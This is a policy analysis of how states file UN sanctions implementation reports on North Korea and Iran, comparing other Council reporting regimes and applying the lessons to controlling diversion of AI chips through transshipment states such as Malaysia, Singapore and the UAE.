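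Panama's later reporting shows what a useful report can contain. *Note verbale dated 30 November 2018 from the Permanent Mission of Panama* (2018) covers resolution 2397 in about six pages. It cites laws and decrees by number and identifies the offices that handle asset freezes, insurance, immigration, customs and shipping. It gives the names and identification numbers of nine ships that Panama had removed from its register after receiving information about possible violations. Panama had also warned other countries' shipping registries, to stop the owners from moving the ships to another flag.

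This report covers all three activities. The decrees are implementation, the removal of the nine ships is enforcement, and an outsider can check both. The report also shows that Panama, which had stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, had been letting ships suspected of helping North Korea sail under its flag.

### Do missing reports help North Korea?

The Panel of Experts thought that they do. According to GAO, it stated that underreporting gives North Korea more opportunities to continue its banned activities. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

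1. Implementation reports show where a state's laws and procedures fall short.
2. When the UN or other governments learn of a shortfall, they help the state to fix it.
3. States that have received help let less evasion through.

If all three are true, a missing report leaves a weakness in place that North Korea can use.

Reasonable evidence suggests that reports can show shortfalls. Representatives of the 1718 Committee told GAO that they used the reports to find gaps and to choose states for outreach. Panama's 2018 report is detailed enough for this, but the stock statements are not. When a report is missing, the Committee can tell which government to contact but not what that government lacks. In 2017 the UN sent reminders to 128 states that had not reported on resolution 2321.

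There is less evidence that countries get help once their shortfalls are known. In its 2018 report, Panama said it had asked the Panel and another country to identify the areas at sea with the most illegal activity, so that it could track its ships there, and had requested money for the work. It did not say whether it had received any money. Countries can also get help without filing a report. In early 2020, the Small Arms Survey held a workshop with Zambian ministries to prepare the country's first report, which Zambia had not sent by October 2022.

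The claim that assistance reduces evasion is the weakest part of the argument, since none of this evidence compares evasion in a country before and after it received assistance. The coal trade suggests that stopping a cargo in one country may only move it to another. When China suspended its imports, the coal went to Vietnam, which had reported on all three resolutions by April 2015, and to Malaysia, which had reported on none. Assistance would also do little about China and Russia, which already have more than enough officials to enforce the sanctions. Even if it worked perfectly everywhere else, about half of the evasion that the UN detected would remain.

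The overall figures also don't show that reporting leads to enforcement. Within eight months of resolution 2321, 78 states had reported on it, more than for any earlier resolution at the same stage. Yet the Panel estimated that North Korea had earned at least $270 million from banned exports during the six months under review, and wrote that implementation lagged "far behind what is necessary". Evasion might still have been worse without the reports, and the Council had recently banned more kinds of trade, so there was more to evade.

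The *Chong Chon Gang* case is good evidence that a report can lead to action, but the report in that case was an incident report. After Panama gave notice and the UN Panel of Experts investigated, the UN Security Council's 1718 Committee described the case to all member states in its *Nota orientativa núm. 5 para la aplicación de resoluciones* (2014). On the same day, it put the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management, on the sanctions list, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Designates Entity Subject to Measures Imposed by Resolution 1718* (2014). The Panel found that by early 2017 governments had kept the ships that the Council listed as the company's assets out of foreign ports, though North Korea adapted by disguising its ships. No comparable sequence is on record for an implementation report, whether missing or completed.

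### The objection that reports are paperwork

A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that officials should spend their time enforcing sanctions at ports rather than writing reports, since some reports are little more than paperwork. Panama told the Committee in 2018 that it had issued no work permits to North Koreans. It still had to file two reports on North Korean workers sent home, the first due in March 2019. The Permanent Mission of Panama to the United Nations (2021) eventually sent both together. North Korea seems to have gained nothing from the delay.

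A report with real content is more useful because it can name the office responsible, as Panama's did in 2006 when it identified the customs directorate. If another government later suspects a ship in the canal, it knows whom to call. Writing the report can also expose a missing law. Panama's 2006 report described powers to inspect cargo but did not mention licensing of dual-use goods. According to the 2018 report, Panama was still putting into effect a May 2017 decree on such goods.

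The most valuable use of a report may be to give outsiders a statement they can check. Albright and colleagues later found no licensing process for dual-use goods in Panama, so anyone can now ask the Panamanian government what became of its decree. When a government reports only that it has taken all necessary measures, outsiders have nothing specific to ask about. The reply to the skeptic therefore works for reports like Panama's in 2018, but hardly at all for the stock statements.

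It is harder to establish whether writing reports makes governments enforce sanctions better. Atwood and colleagues, who favor more reporting, accept that there is "no simple causal relationship" between reporting and how well a regime works. They cite a 2007 study by SIPRI and Uppsala University, which found that the effectiveness of UN arms embargoes depended mainly on the capacity and will of member states, above all the Security Council's permanent members, arms suppliers, transit countries and the target's neighbors. Governments with more capacity and will are probably also more likely to report, so they could enforce sanctions better even if the reports had no effect.

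Comparing each state's conduct before and after its first report would reduce that problem. But governments often file for a reason that could also change their conduct. For example, if Namibia's conduct changed after its first report, the Panel's earlier questions about its military construction could have caused the change.

Reports can affect a state's conduct from outside only if somebody responds to them, which does not always happen. In the summer of 2021, Panama twice asked the committee for resolution 1540, which covers weapons of mass destruction, to accept an updated table of Panama's laws. After receiving no reply, the Permanent Mission of Panama to the United Nations (2021) wrote again, noting the effort that had gone into compiling the information and asking the chair to publish the table as a national report instead.

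## What makes states file, and who reads the reports

States' willingness to file depends partly on what the UN does with their reports, because a government that expects no reply has little reason to put effort into writing one. Panama, for example, had to write three times to get anyone to look at its table of laws.

### From a diplomatic note to the committee's website

The United Kingdom filed its report on resolution 2397 in the usual way. Its mission in New York sent the report to the chair of the 1718 Committee on 21 March 2018, a day before the deadline, and the UN published it as a numbered document. UK Mission to the UN's *Report of the United Kingdom on the implementation of resolution 2397 (2017)* (2018) begins by explaining that EU decisions and regulations put Council resolutions into British law. Less than two years later the UK left the EU and had to base its sanctions on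 its own legislation. That part of the report was then out of date, but resolution 2397 did not require the UK to send a new one unless the Committee asked. Users of the website therefore have to check separately whether a government's description of its laws is still true.

Until April 2024 the main readers were the eight members of the Panel of Experts, who specialized in subjects such as customs, finance and shipping. They also had to investigate violations. According to GAO, the Panel complained that reports that were late or lacked detail made it harder to analyze what states were doing. The usual follow-up was a reminder to states that had sent nothing. GAO describes no similar routine for states whose reports were too vague to use.

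Information about a violation gets more attention than an implementation report, which prompts no comparable response. According to a UN Security Council fact sheet on the Iran committee (2010), the committee can respond to an incident by warning all states about a new method of evasion. The chair normally tells the Council about violations in a briefing every 90 days, and the Council can then consider tighter enforcement.

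States face no penalty for failing to report. The Panel had no enforcement powers. The Committee can put people, companies and ships on the sanctions list, and it listed 13 ships on a single day in March 2018 (1718 Committee, 2018). But all 32 names listed by 2015 were North Korean or connected with North Korea, and the UN has never punished a government for a missing report. It is hard to see how the Committee could, because all fifteen members would have to agree and some have had missing reports of their own. Angola and Chad, for example, sat on the Council in 2015, and neither had filed anything on North Korea by that April.

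### What the remedies achieved

Since the UN could not punish states for not reporting, it tried to make reports easier to write and reminded governments to send them. The checklist template required the least effort of these remedies, but nobody seems to have counted how many states used it, so the number of reports that resulted from it is unknown.

The Iran sanctions offer a rough test of whether written guidance gets states to report. The 1737 Committee issued an assistance notice and a hand-out for member states (1737 Committee 2010), and in March 2011 it agreed to consider issuing further optional guidance on how to submit reports (1737 Committee 2012). The number of reports on resolution 1737 rose only from 92 at the end of 2010 to 96 a year later, and the five combined reports sent in 2011 are enough to explain that increase. The guidance may have prompted those five, since a good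 template makes a combined report much easier to write.

The 95 reminder letters that the Panel counted in its 2015 report did little better. Even if they prompted all of the roughly four first reports that followed by early 2016, only about one letter in 24 worked. Letters take little effort to send, so the low success rate is no reason to stop sending them, but it suggests that few of these governments had simply forgotten to file. Reminders may work better on states that have filed before. Guatemala, which had reported on all eight resolutions, answered the August 2024 communication in 17 days.

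The Committee's list of 25 to 30 states for outreach was sensible because it concentrated effort on governments that might respond. GAO did not name the states, and no published follow-up gives the number that filed. The number of states that had never filed fell by 31 between April 2015 and October 2022, close to the length of the list, but this could easily be a coincidence. El Salvador, Eritrea, and Bosnia and Herzegovina all filed their first reports in that period, and El Salvador and Eritrea covered all eight resolutions. Anyone with the list could quickly check whether those three states were on it.

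GAO's only recommendation was that the US State Department work with the Security Council to get states technical help with their reports, and the department agreed. At the time, the Committee and the Panel gave only limited help, and only when a state asked for it. A ministry with nobody assigned to the subject is unlikely to ask. The clearest published case of help with a report on North Korea is the Small Arms Survey's workshop in Zambia, and Zambia had not filed more than two years later. That one case doesn't show that help is useless, but GAO based its recommendation on officials' opinions about what states lacked and gave no example of a state that had filed because of such help.

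### Why filing rose after 2016

About 68 percent of the reports on North Korea arrived after 2016, but much of that increase reflects the number of new resolutions. Five of the eight resolutions that call for reports date from 2016 and 2017, and they would account for about 63 percent of the reports if all eight had drawn equal numbers. The real excess is probably larger than this difference of five percentage points, because reports on resolution 2270 were due in May 2016 and many must have arrived that year, which leaves them out of the 68 percent.

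Comparing the resolutions a similar time after adoption is more informative. The next table uses counts from the Arms Control Association, the Panel of Experts, Security Council Report and the 1718 Committee.

| Resolution | Adopted | Time since adoption | States that had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | 6 months | 68 |
| 1874 | June 2009 | 10–11 months | 48 |
| 2321 | November 2016 | 8 months | 78 |
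| 2371 | August 2017 | 12 months | 82 |
| 2375 | September 2017 | 11 months | 81 |
| 2397 | December 2017 | 12 months | 66 |

After about 11 months, 81 states had reported on resolution 2375, compared with 48 on resolution 1874. That is a real improvement, and the number of resolutions can't explain it. But resolution 1718 had drawn 68 reports in six months, so part of the later rise was a recovery from a slump. Resolution 2397, which made reporting mandatory, had fewer reports after a year than resolution 2371 had after the same time. Fatigue may have kept the number down, but the mandatory wording clearly did not produce a surge.

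The fall in the number of states that have never filed is better evidence of change, because governments that already report regularly can't contribute to it. Between spring 2010 and April 2015, 18 of the 111 remaining states filed for the first time, or 3 to 4 percent a year. From then until October 2022, 31 of the remaining 93 filed, or about 5 percent a year. The rate rose slightly even though the states easiest to persuade had presumably filed already. But the Council had also given these states five new occasions to file, and each new resolution renewed the request.

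Political attention most likely explains the timing. North Korea tested nuclear weapons twice in 2016 and again in September 2017, the year it first tested intercontinental missiles. The Council adopted five resolutions in 22 months, adding bans on trade in coal, seafood and textiles, which affected many more companies than the earlier bans on missile parts. The checklist and reminder letters were already in use by early 2015, so they can't explain why filing picked up later, although they may have helped governments that had become interested for other reasons.

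### Resolutions that nearly every state answered

The Security Council has received much better responses to some of its other requests. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which orders states to criminalize the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven, and calls on them to report within 90 days. By the end of 2003, all 191 states then in the UN had reported at least once.

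Nearly every state has filed a first report under Resolution 1540. In March 2026, Security Council Report (2026) still put the number at 185, which left eight states that had not filed one.

Reporting was much worse under the sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban, which began with resolution 1267 in 1999. In January 2003 the Council called upon all states to send an updated report within 90 days. About six months after the deadline, fewer than half had done so, though more reports came in later.

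| Request | States that had reported at least once | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373, terrorism | 191 of 191 | 100% | End of 2003 |
| Resolution 1540, weapons of mass destruction | 185 of 193 | 96% | March 2026 |
| North Korea sanctions | 130 of 192 | 68% | October 2022 |
| Iran sanctions | 101 of 192 | 53% | End of 2011 |
| Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions, 2003 request | Fewer than half of 191 | Under 50% | Autumn 2003 |

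The table overstates some of the gaps because states had longer to answer some requests than others. They have had more than 21 years to answer resolution 1540, but had had only about nine months to answer the 2003 request on Al-Qaida when those reports were counted. If the number of states that have never reported on North Korea keeps falling by about four a year, it will reach eight around 2035, about 29 years after resolution 1718.

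Legal force doesn't explain the ranking. The Council only "calls upon" states to report under resolutions 1373 and 1540, yet these have the best reporting records. According to the 1737 Committee (2007), the Council "decided" that states would report on Iran. Five years later, barely half had done so.

A standing expert staff doesn't seem to be enough either. The committee on Al-Qaida has had one, the Monitoring Team, for most of its history. The Council requires a report from the team every six months, and the thirty-sixth went to the committee in 2025. The North Korea committee had its Panel from 2009, and the number of states that had never filed fell only slowly. How experts use the reports may matter more than whether a committee has experts. Under resolution 1373, the committee's experts replied to first reports with written questions and asked for further reports, so governments could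 see that somebody had read what they sent. Many governments later complained about the workload.

Some governments may find it easier to report under resolutions 1373 and 1540 because neither targets a particular country. A report on North Korea is a small public act against its government, which could be awkward for a state with old military ties to it. But the 2003 request for reports on Al-Qaida didn't target a government either, since the Taliban had lost power in 2001, and the early response was still poor.

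Assistance is the most visible part of the work on resolution 1540. In the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), the chair listed 46 states and 20 organizations that offer help. Only five new requests had come in that year, so requests seem scarcer than offers. In 2025 the committee and its experts visited four states, at their invitation, to help with voluntary action plans. This assistance helps governments carry out the resolution, but nearly all of them had filed a first report before 2025, so it is little evidence of what made them file.

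The 1540 committee addresses one known cause of missing reports by asking each government to name a point of contact, who is supposed to handle the committee's requests. By March 2026, 157 governments had done so. This probably helps more with later reports than with first ones, since a state that ignores the committee is unlikely to appoint a contact.

The last eight states have still not filed, despite repeated requests. The 1540 Committee (2025) contacted them in June 2024, held bilateral meetings to encourage them to file, and wrote again in September 2025. The total was still 185 in March 2026, so 21 months of direct contact had apparently produced no reports. These are the hardest cases, and the same effort might achieve more with the 62 states that never filed on North Korea, most of which have shown that they can write a report. Kaab TV names Somalia as one of the eight, though Somalia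 now helps oversee the reporting request as a member of the Security Council.

Political pressure best explains why so many states reported under resolution 1373. The United States had just been attacked, and few governments wanted to be on a short list of states that had not replied. States never faced that kind of pressure over resolution 1540, and its near-complete reporting record probably owes more to two decades of repeated requests on an uncontroversial subject.

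### Who reads the North Korea reports now

The Panel of Experts on North Korea released its last report on 7 March 2024, three weeks before Russia vetoed the Panel's renewal. The sanctions and the 1718 Committee continue, as Council members noted at a May 2025 meeting recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025). Governments still send reports to the Committee, as Guatemala, Egypt and Qatar did later in 2024, but the Committee has no independent experts to read them.

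The Panel's end may not reduce the number of reports much, because its reminders seem to have achieved little. It probably reduces their usefulness more. The Panel could compare a government's account of its laws with what the Panel's investigators had found in that country's ports and banks, and it published its criticism twice a year. The Committee's members are diplomats with many other duties, and any one of them can block a critical finding.

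On 16 October 2024, eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN to replace the Panel. The UN Digital Library describes its task as monitoring and reporting violations and evasion of the sanctions. This task includes the Panel's investigations but not the collection of implementation reports, and no state has a duty to send the team anything. The team may well detect as much as the Panel did, because its members include the United States, Japan and South Korea, which have good intelligence on North Korea. But a government that distrusts the United States has less reason to answer the team's questions than the Panel's.

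The team can put its findings before the Council but can't make the Council act on them. In 2025 its members had a report circulated as a Council document and, in an accompanying letter, encouraged the 1718 Committee to consider the violations described in the report (UN Security Council, 2025). Much of the letter is about military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Because Russia sits on the Committee, it can block action on evidence against itself. In April 2026, *DPRK Korea* (UN News, 2026) described international support for the sanctions as in doubt.

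### The disputed committee on Iran

Resolution 2231 suspended the UN sanctions on Iran as part of the 2015 nuclear agreement, but it included the snapback procedure for restoring them. If a party to the agreement notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the sanctions would return by default, a veto could not prevent it. France, Germany and the UK gave notice on 28 August 2025, and a vote to continue the relief failed on 19 September. According to the three countries, the sanctions returned at the end of that month, together with the 1737 Committee and its panel of experts.

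Russia and China say that none of this happened. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026) records the debate at a Council meeting on 10 March 2026. Russia argued mainly that the Europeans had lost the right to use the agreement's procedures by breaking it themselves, for example by keeping their own sanctions after October 2023, and that they had failed to go through its dispute process first. In Russia's view, the notice was therefore void, and resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 with nothing to replace it. France replied that the three governments had followed the resolution's snapback paragraphs and that the UN Secretariat had recognized the result.

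The American ambassador added that Russia and China's formal objection to the committee's report showed that the committee existed. This argument is weak, since a government may object to a report because it denies the issuing body's authority. Governments' use of the committee is better evidence that it exists in practice. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze between late September 2025 and early June 2026 and objected to none. In each case Russia and China wrote that they did not recognize the committee.

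The committee can do little else. Before the nuclear agreement, its chair briefed the Council regularly, and the 1737 Committee (2013) lists four briefings in that year. Since the snapback, it has not adopted any reports. The United States drafted one in March 2026 and Colombia another in June, each while holding the Council's rotating presidency, and Russia and China objected to both. They blocked the committee's work again in September, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). The committee also has no agreed chair, and by June the dispute had kept the Council from agreeing on 2026 chairs for its other committees, including the one that receives reports on North Korea.

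The restored panel never started work. The UN's political affairs chief proposed eight experts, but appointing them required consensus. The Council had gone a full year without agreeing on any experts when, on 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Eleven members voted in favor, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The British ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions remained binding on every member state but that the panel would no longer operate (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026).

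Western governments are now considering a multilateral team to monitor sanctions on Iran, like the one they set up for North Korea. France's ambassador raised the possibility of a team that would include France, Germany, the UK and the United States, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a team could publish evidence of violations, but states would still owe their implementation reports to the 1737 Committee.

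### Has anyone filed a new report on Iran?

No new implementation report on Iran has become public since the snapback, and probably none exists. Security Council Report's account of the June draft mentions the exemption requests, a proposed update to the sanctions list and the eight proposed experts, but no implementation reports. This is only an account of a draft that the committee never adopted, but the committee's reports for 2007, 2010 and 2013 each had a section on implementation reports from states, so a new implementation report would normally have been mentioned. When France wanted to show in March that governments were applying the sanctions again, it cited the exemption requests, although a new implementation report would have been better evidence.

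Even a government that fully accepts the snapback may think it has nothing to send, so the lack of new reports doesn't mean that most governments side with Russia and China. The deadlines in the restored resolutions had all passed by the end of 2010, and about a hundred states reported at the time. Those states would have good reason to update their reports, since their laws have changed, but no new deadline requires them to. If the sanctions are back in force, most of the 91 states that had filed nothing by the end of 2011 probably still owe the report that resolution 1737 required by February 2007.

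A government that filed a report would also be taking a side. States that asked the committee for exemptions had a practical reason to put up with a letter from Moscow and Beijing, because they had money to release. A state filing an implementation report would get the same letter without that financial reason to accept it.

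## AI chips in transshipment states

The North Korea record suggests a pessimistic argument about AI chips, which often cross several borders before anyone switches them on. It has three steps:

1. An AI compute regime needs transshipment states to control re-exports, meaning shipments of imported chips to a third country.
2. Some of these states lack the law, the staff or the interest to do so, as many did under the sanctions.
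3. Diverted chips, those that end up with a buyer the rules forbid, would therefore pass through these states without anyone reporting them.

The second step is the easiest to check, because the states in question have a filing record on North Korea.

### Eight states on the chip routes

The next table covers eight states whose ports, airports or trading firms lie between the chip makers and countries that the United States wants to stop from getting advanced chips. The resolution counts for Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) come from Atwood and colleagues. The counts for the other four states are minimums, added up from GAO's list and the reports those states sent later.

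| State | Reported on by April 2015 (of 3) | Reported on in all (of 8) | Main export-control law | Transit and re-export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 8 | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 | Covered, though not every listed item needs a transit permit |
| Malaysia | 0 | 8 | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Covered; AI chips of US origin added in July 2025 |
| UAE | 1 | 5 | Federal Decree-Law 43 of 2021 | Covered |
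| Thailand | 2 | At least 7 | Act on trade in weapons of mass destruction items, 2019 | Covered on paper |
| Indonesia | 1 | At least 2 | General trade law of 2014, nothing comprehensive on dual-use goods | No general licensing |
| Vietnam | 3 | 8 | Foreign trade law of 2017; strategic trade decree of October 2025 | Covered since the decree |
| India | 2 | At least 3 | Foreign trade act of 1992; weapons of mass destruction act of 2005 | Covered by the 2005 act |
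| Turkey | 2 | At least 5 | Several separate laws and decrees | Unclear |

All eight states have filed at least one report. By April 2015, the UAE had reported on resolution 1718 and Thailand on 1718 and 1874, though both still had reports missing. Malaysia was the only one of the eight that had filed none. It had passed a serious export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, in 2010, but about five years later it still had not told the 1718 Committee about it. By October 2022, Malaysia had reported on all eight resolutions.

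The United Arab Emirates also became more punctual. Its *Letter dated 7 November 2016* (2016), on resolution 2270, was about five months late, and its *Letter dated 2 June 2017* (2017), on resolution 2321, was about three months late. Its *Letter dated 22 March 2019* (2019), on resolution 2397, bears the due date for midterm reports on North Korean workers.

Thailand sent a combined report in December 2017 on the four resolutions adopted between March 2016 and September 2017. According to NK News, it was the country's first since 2009. Thailand described maritime inspections and said it had refused visas to several North Koreans who wanted training in satellite technology. Its report on resolution 2397, *Note verbale dated 22 March 2018* (Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations, 2018), came on the day of the deadline.

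India met the same deadline. *Nota verbal de fecha 22 de marzo de 2018* (Permanent Mission of India to the United Nations, 2018) lists an order of 5 March on asset freezes, travel, finance and transport, and a trade notice of 7 March, with the number of each and the act under which it was issued. India had also sent two reports in 2017, so its reports almost certainly cover more than the three resolutions in the table.

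Turkey is harder to judge because it has adopted changes to UN sanctions quickly but been slow to answer a request about its laws. Its *Note verbale dated 17 April 2017* (Permanent Mission of Turkey to the United Nations, 2017) uses the optional checklist and cites a cabinet decree by number. Its *Note verbale dated 3 May 2024* (Permanent Mission of Türkiye to the United Nations, 2024) gives the dates of three changes to the UN sanctions list and of the Turkish decrees that adopted them, which followed 29, 29 and 12 days later. But Turkey took about five years to send the 1540 Committee its comments on the table of its laws, answering a March 2020 request in 2025.

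Indonesia has the lowest overall count in the table and the weakest export-control law, but it has acted against North Korea. *Note verbale dated 2 April 2019* (Permanent Mission of Indonesia to the United Nations, 2019) describes the *Wise Honest*, a ship Indonesia had detained since April 2018. After the court proceedings ended, Indonesia began sending the 25 crew members home and agreed to another country's request to seize the ship.

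The second step of the argument therefore looks weaker for these states than for UN members in general. Seven of the eight have a law that covers dual-use goods in some form, and all of them have written to the 1718 Committee. But Vietnam had reported on all eight resolutions years before its strategic trade decree, so a state can file every report and still lack some of the laws. Thailand is one of the countries where Albright and colleagues found a statute but no licensing process.

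### A law that doesn't list the chips

A more serious gap is in the lists of controlled goods. States mostly copy their national lists from those of the supplier groups, but the American limits on AI chips, first imposed in October 2022, did not come from those groups. A transshipment state can therefore have an exemplary export-control law and still require no license for an AI chip.

Malaysia got around this with its catch-all rule. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the country's trade ministry, MITI, announced on 14 July 2025 that all such movements needed a permit from that day. The clause it used requires a company to give at least 30 days' notice before it exports, transships or brings into transit an unlisted item that it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect will be misused.

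Using this clause was quick, but it could make prosecutions harder. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the clause concerns items that may help to spread weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), from a Malaysian firm, likewise describes the directive's purpose as restricting chips that may be used in activities relating to such weapons. A trader whose customer wanted to train a chatbot could argue that he did not suspect any link to these weapons. The ministry's statement that *all* exports need a permit suggests that it would reject this defense, but a judge might accept it. Malaysia could remove the doubt by adding the chips to the Strategic Items List.

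The phrase "of US origin" sets another limit. It evidently refers to chips from American designers, most of which are made in Taiwan, and it excludes chips designed in China. An AI compute regime would presumably count both.

Singapore's government, by contrast, said in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies in Singapore to respect them where they applied. This is a defensible view of international law. But it means that sending an AI chip onward can break American rules without breaking Singapore's, even though Singapore had one of the region's earliest export-control laws and has reported on every North Korea resolution. For the sanctions, the Security Council supplied a list that bound every state. An AI compute regime would need its own agreed list before a missing law in any one state mattered much.

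### How many chips are diverted

All estimates of diversion are rough because the people involved hide it. One method is to compare two countries' records of the same trade. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for the research organization Epoch AI, uses this method. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

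Some of the gap may come from how customs services record trade. They usually list an import under the country that made the goods, and an export under the last destination they know of. A server built in Malaysia and sold lawfully through Hong Kong would appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The comparison is good evidence that something went unrecorded, but weaker evidence of how much of it was forbidden.

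In October 2026, Malaysia seized a shipment of 30 servers worth about $12 million, or $400,000 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 8,000 servers, which would hold about 64,000 chips if each server had the usual eight.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, used other evidence in 2025, including press accounts and Chinese sellers' advertised prices. It estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is so wide that the middle figure should carry little weight. Still, both estimates suggest tens of thousands of chips a year, far more than any government has publicly reported intercepting.

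### Seizures and prosecutions

Malaysian customs has announced two seizures under the permit rule. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were in transit to another place in Asia and needed a permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes the second seizure, in October, of a shipment also travelling from one Asian country to another.

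These seizures count against the third step of the argument, at least for Malaysia. The country wrote a rule, its officers applied it at an airport, and the public heard about it. But the 102 servers are just over one percent of the 8,000 that the trade gap might represent, and the two figures cover different years. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether the rule now deters most smugglers or catches only a few.

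The announcements also left out much of what another government would want to know. According to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), officials did not name the chip maker, the final recipient, or the cargo's origin and destination countries. They may have been protecting an investigation. Under the North Korea sanctions, a state that seizes suspect cargo must promptly send the details to a committee, which can keep them confidential. There is no such committee for AI chips, so Malaysia could either publish the details or share them privately with selected partners.

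In November 2026 a Chinese national faced charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, nine times as many as in the two airport seizures combined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia and Singapore were investigating, and a company at the center of a related controversy had announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. A national chip register would require such audits routinely.

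In an earlier case, in February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud. They were accused of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The government valued the servers at about $390 million and said it did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore had apparently found no breach of its own export-control law, which fits its position on other countries' controls. Fraud law worked as a substitute because the supplier had asked about the end user, so it may not apply when a supplier doesn't ask.

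A third case began in the United States. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in Texas, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The US Justice Department said they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, some to China. The United States has the strictest chip controls in the world and has reported on every North Korea resolution. Smugglers can evidently get chips out of a state with the laws, staff and motivation to stop them, so better controls in transshipment states would not end diversion.

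### Following thirty servers

Suppose a factory in Taiwan finishes 30 servers with eight AI chips each, and the first buyer is a cloud company in a transshipment state. The chip designer and the factory know the buyer's name and the serial numbers of all 240 chips. If the regime doesn't require them to report the sale, the first missing report that matters would be a company's, because without it the buyer's government has no outside figure to compare with its own.

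Customs at the airport records the arrival of 30 servers. Ordinary trade statistics don't separate AI servers from other servers, so the official record gives their value and weight but not the number of chips. At this point, before anyone has done anything wrong, the government loses track of the chips unless it keeps a register of them.

The cloud company installs ten servers and sells the other twenty to a firm in a country that the regime does not allow to have them. If the state's law doesn't cover re-exports, or its control list leaves out AI chips, the twenty servers leave lawfully, nobody has to ask who will use them, and the diversion stays completely hidden at this stage. If the state has a permit rule like Malaysia's, exporting the servers without a permit is an offense, but an officer still has to notice the cargo, which is unlikely without inspections.

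Suppose a transshipment state imports 30 AI servers in a year, issues no re-export permits and has 10 of the servers in use at the end of the year. If its annual report to the regime must include these numbers, readers can see that 20 servers are missing. They can't see this if the state files no report, writes only about its commitment to responsible AI, or only describes its laws, even if that description is accurate and complete.

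The last chance to detect the servers is in the country where they end up. Its customs service may well record them as imports, because it has no reason to hide goods that its own law allows. China's trade figures included such imports from Malaysia, and a researcher in another country found the gap in the trade figures without a report from either government to any committee.

A missing report conceals a diversion only if nobody else has counted the same chips. North Korea's arms deals seldom left a second set of records, and the 1718 Committee depended heavily on what governments chose to tell it. For AI chips, the maker's sales, the transshipment state's permits and the destination's imports can be checked against one another if somebody has access to all three and the time to do it.

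### What the large ports show

Atwood and colleagues found better reporting by states with large ports in every region, not only in Africa and the Americas, which is more good news for the regime. These states were the 42 UN members that had the 98 largest container ports in 2020. The last entry for Oceania is calculated from the filings of its 14 members.

| Region | Average for states with a large port | Average for the region |
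|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Americas | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Asia | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Europe | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Oceania | 8.0 (Australia only) | 1.3 |

About two-thirds of port traffic passed through nine countries: China, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United States and Vietnam. All of them had reported on all eight resolutions except the UAE, which had reported on five. Bangladesh is the clear exception among port states, since it has one large port but had filed no report on North Korea. Most of the 62 states that never filed handle little of the world's cargo, so a compute regime could work with many reports missing if the right forty or so governments filed.

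This is the best reason to doubt that the gaps in the sanctions record would carry over to chips, but it has two weaknesses. First, China is one of the nine, and its filings are complete even though the Panel of Experts found more evasion there than anywhere else. Second, the data are for seaports, while Malaysia made both of its seizures at an airport. Thirty servers worth $12 million are small and valuable enough to fly. If the main hubs became too strict, a smuggler could use an airport in a country with little cargo and no filing record, much as North Korean coal went to Malaysia and Vietnam when China stopped buying it. The countries that have never filed matter less than their number suggests as long as the trade stays where it is now.

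### American rules and a handful of makers

A restricted chip stays under US licensing rules wherever it goes, so the argument also rests on a false assumption that control ends when a chip leaves the maker's country. Sending one from Malaysia to China can require a US license, just as sending it from California would. The foreign direct product rule extends this to many goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, including advanced chips from factories in Taiwan. If a transshipment state has no export-control law, a re-export through it may be legal there and still be a crime under US law.

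These rules apply more widely than American officials can enforce them. Officials can't open a crate in Kuala Lumpur or search a warehouse in Dubai without the local government's agreement. They can prosecute people who enter the United States or whom another country extradites, and they can cut a foreign company off from American suppliers. The threat of losing its supply should work well on a large cloud company, which needs new chips every year, but it does little to deter a small trading firm set up for one sale.

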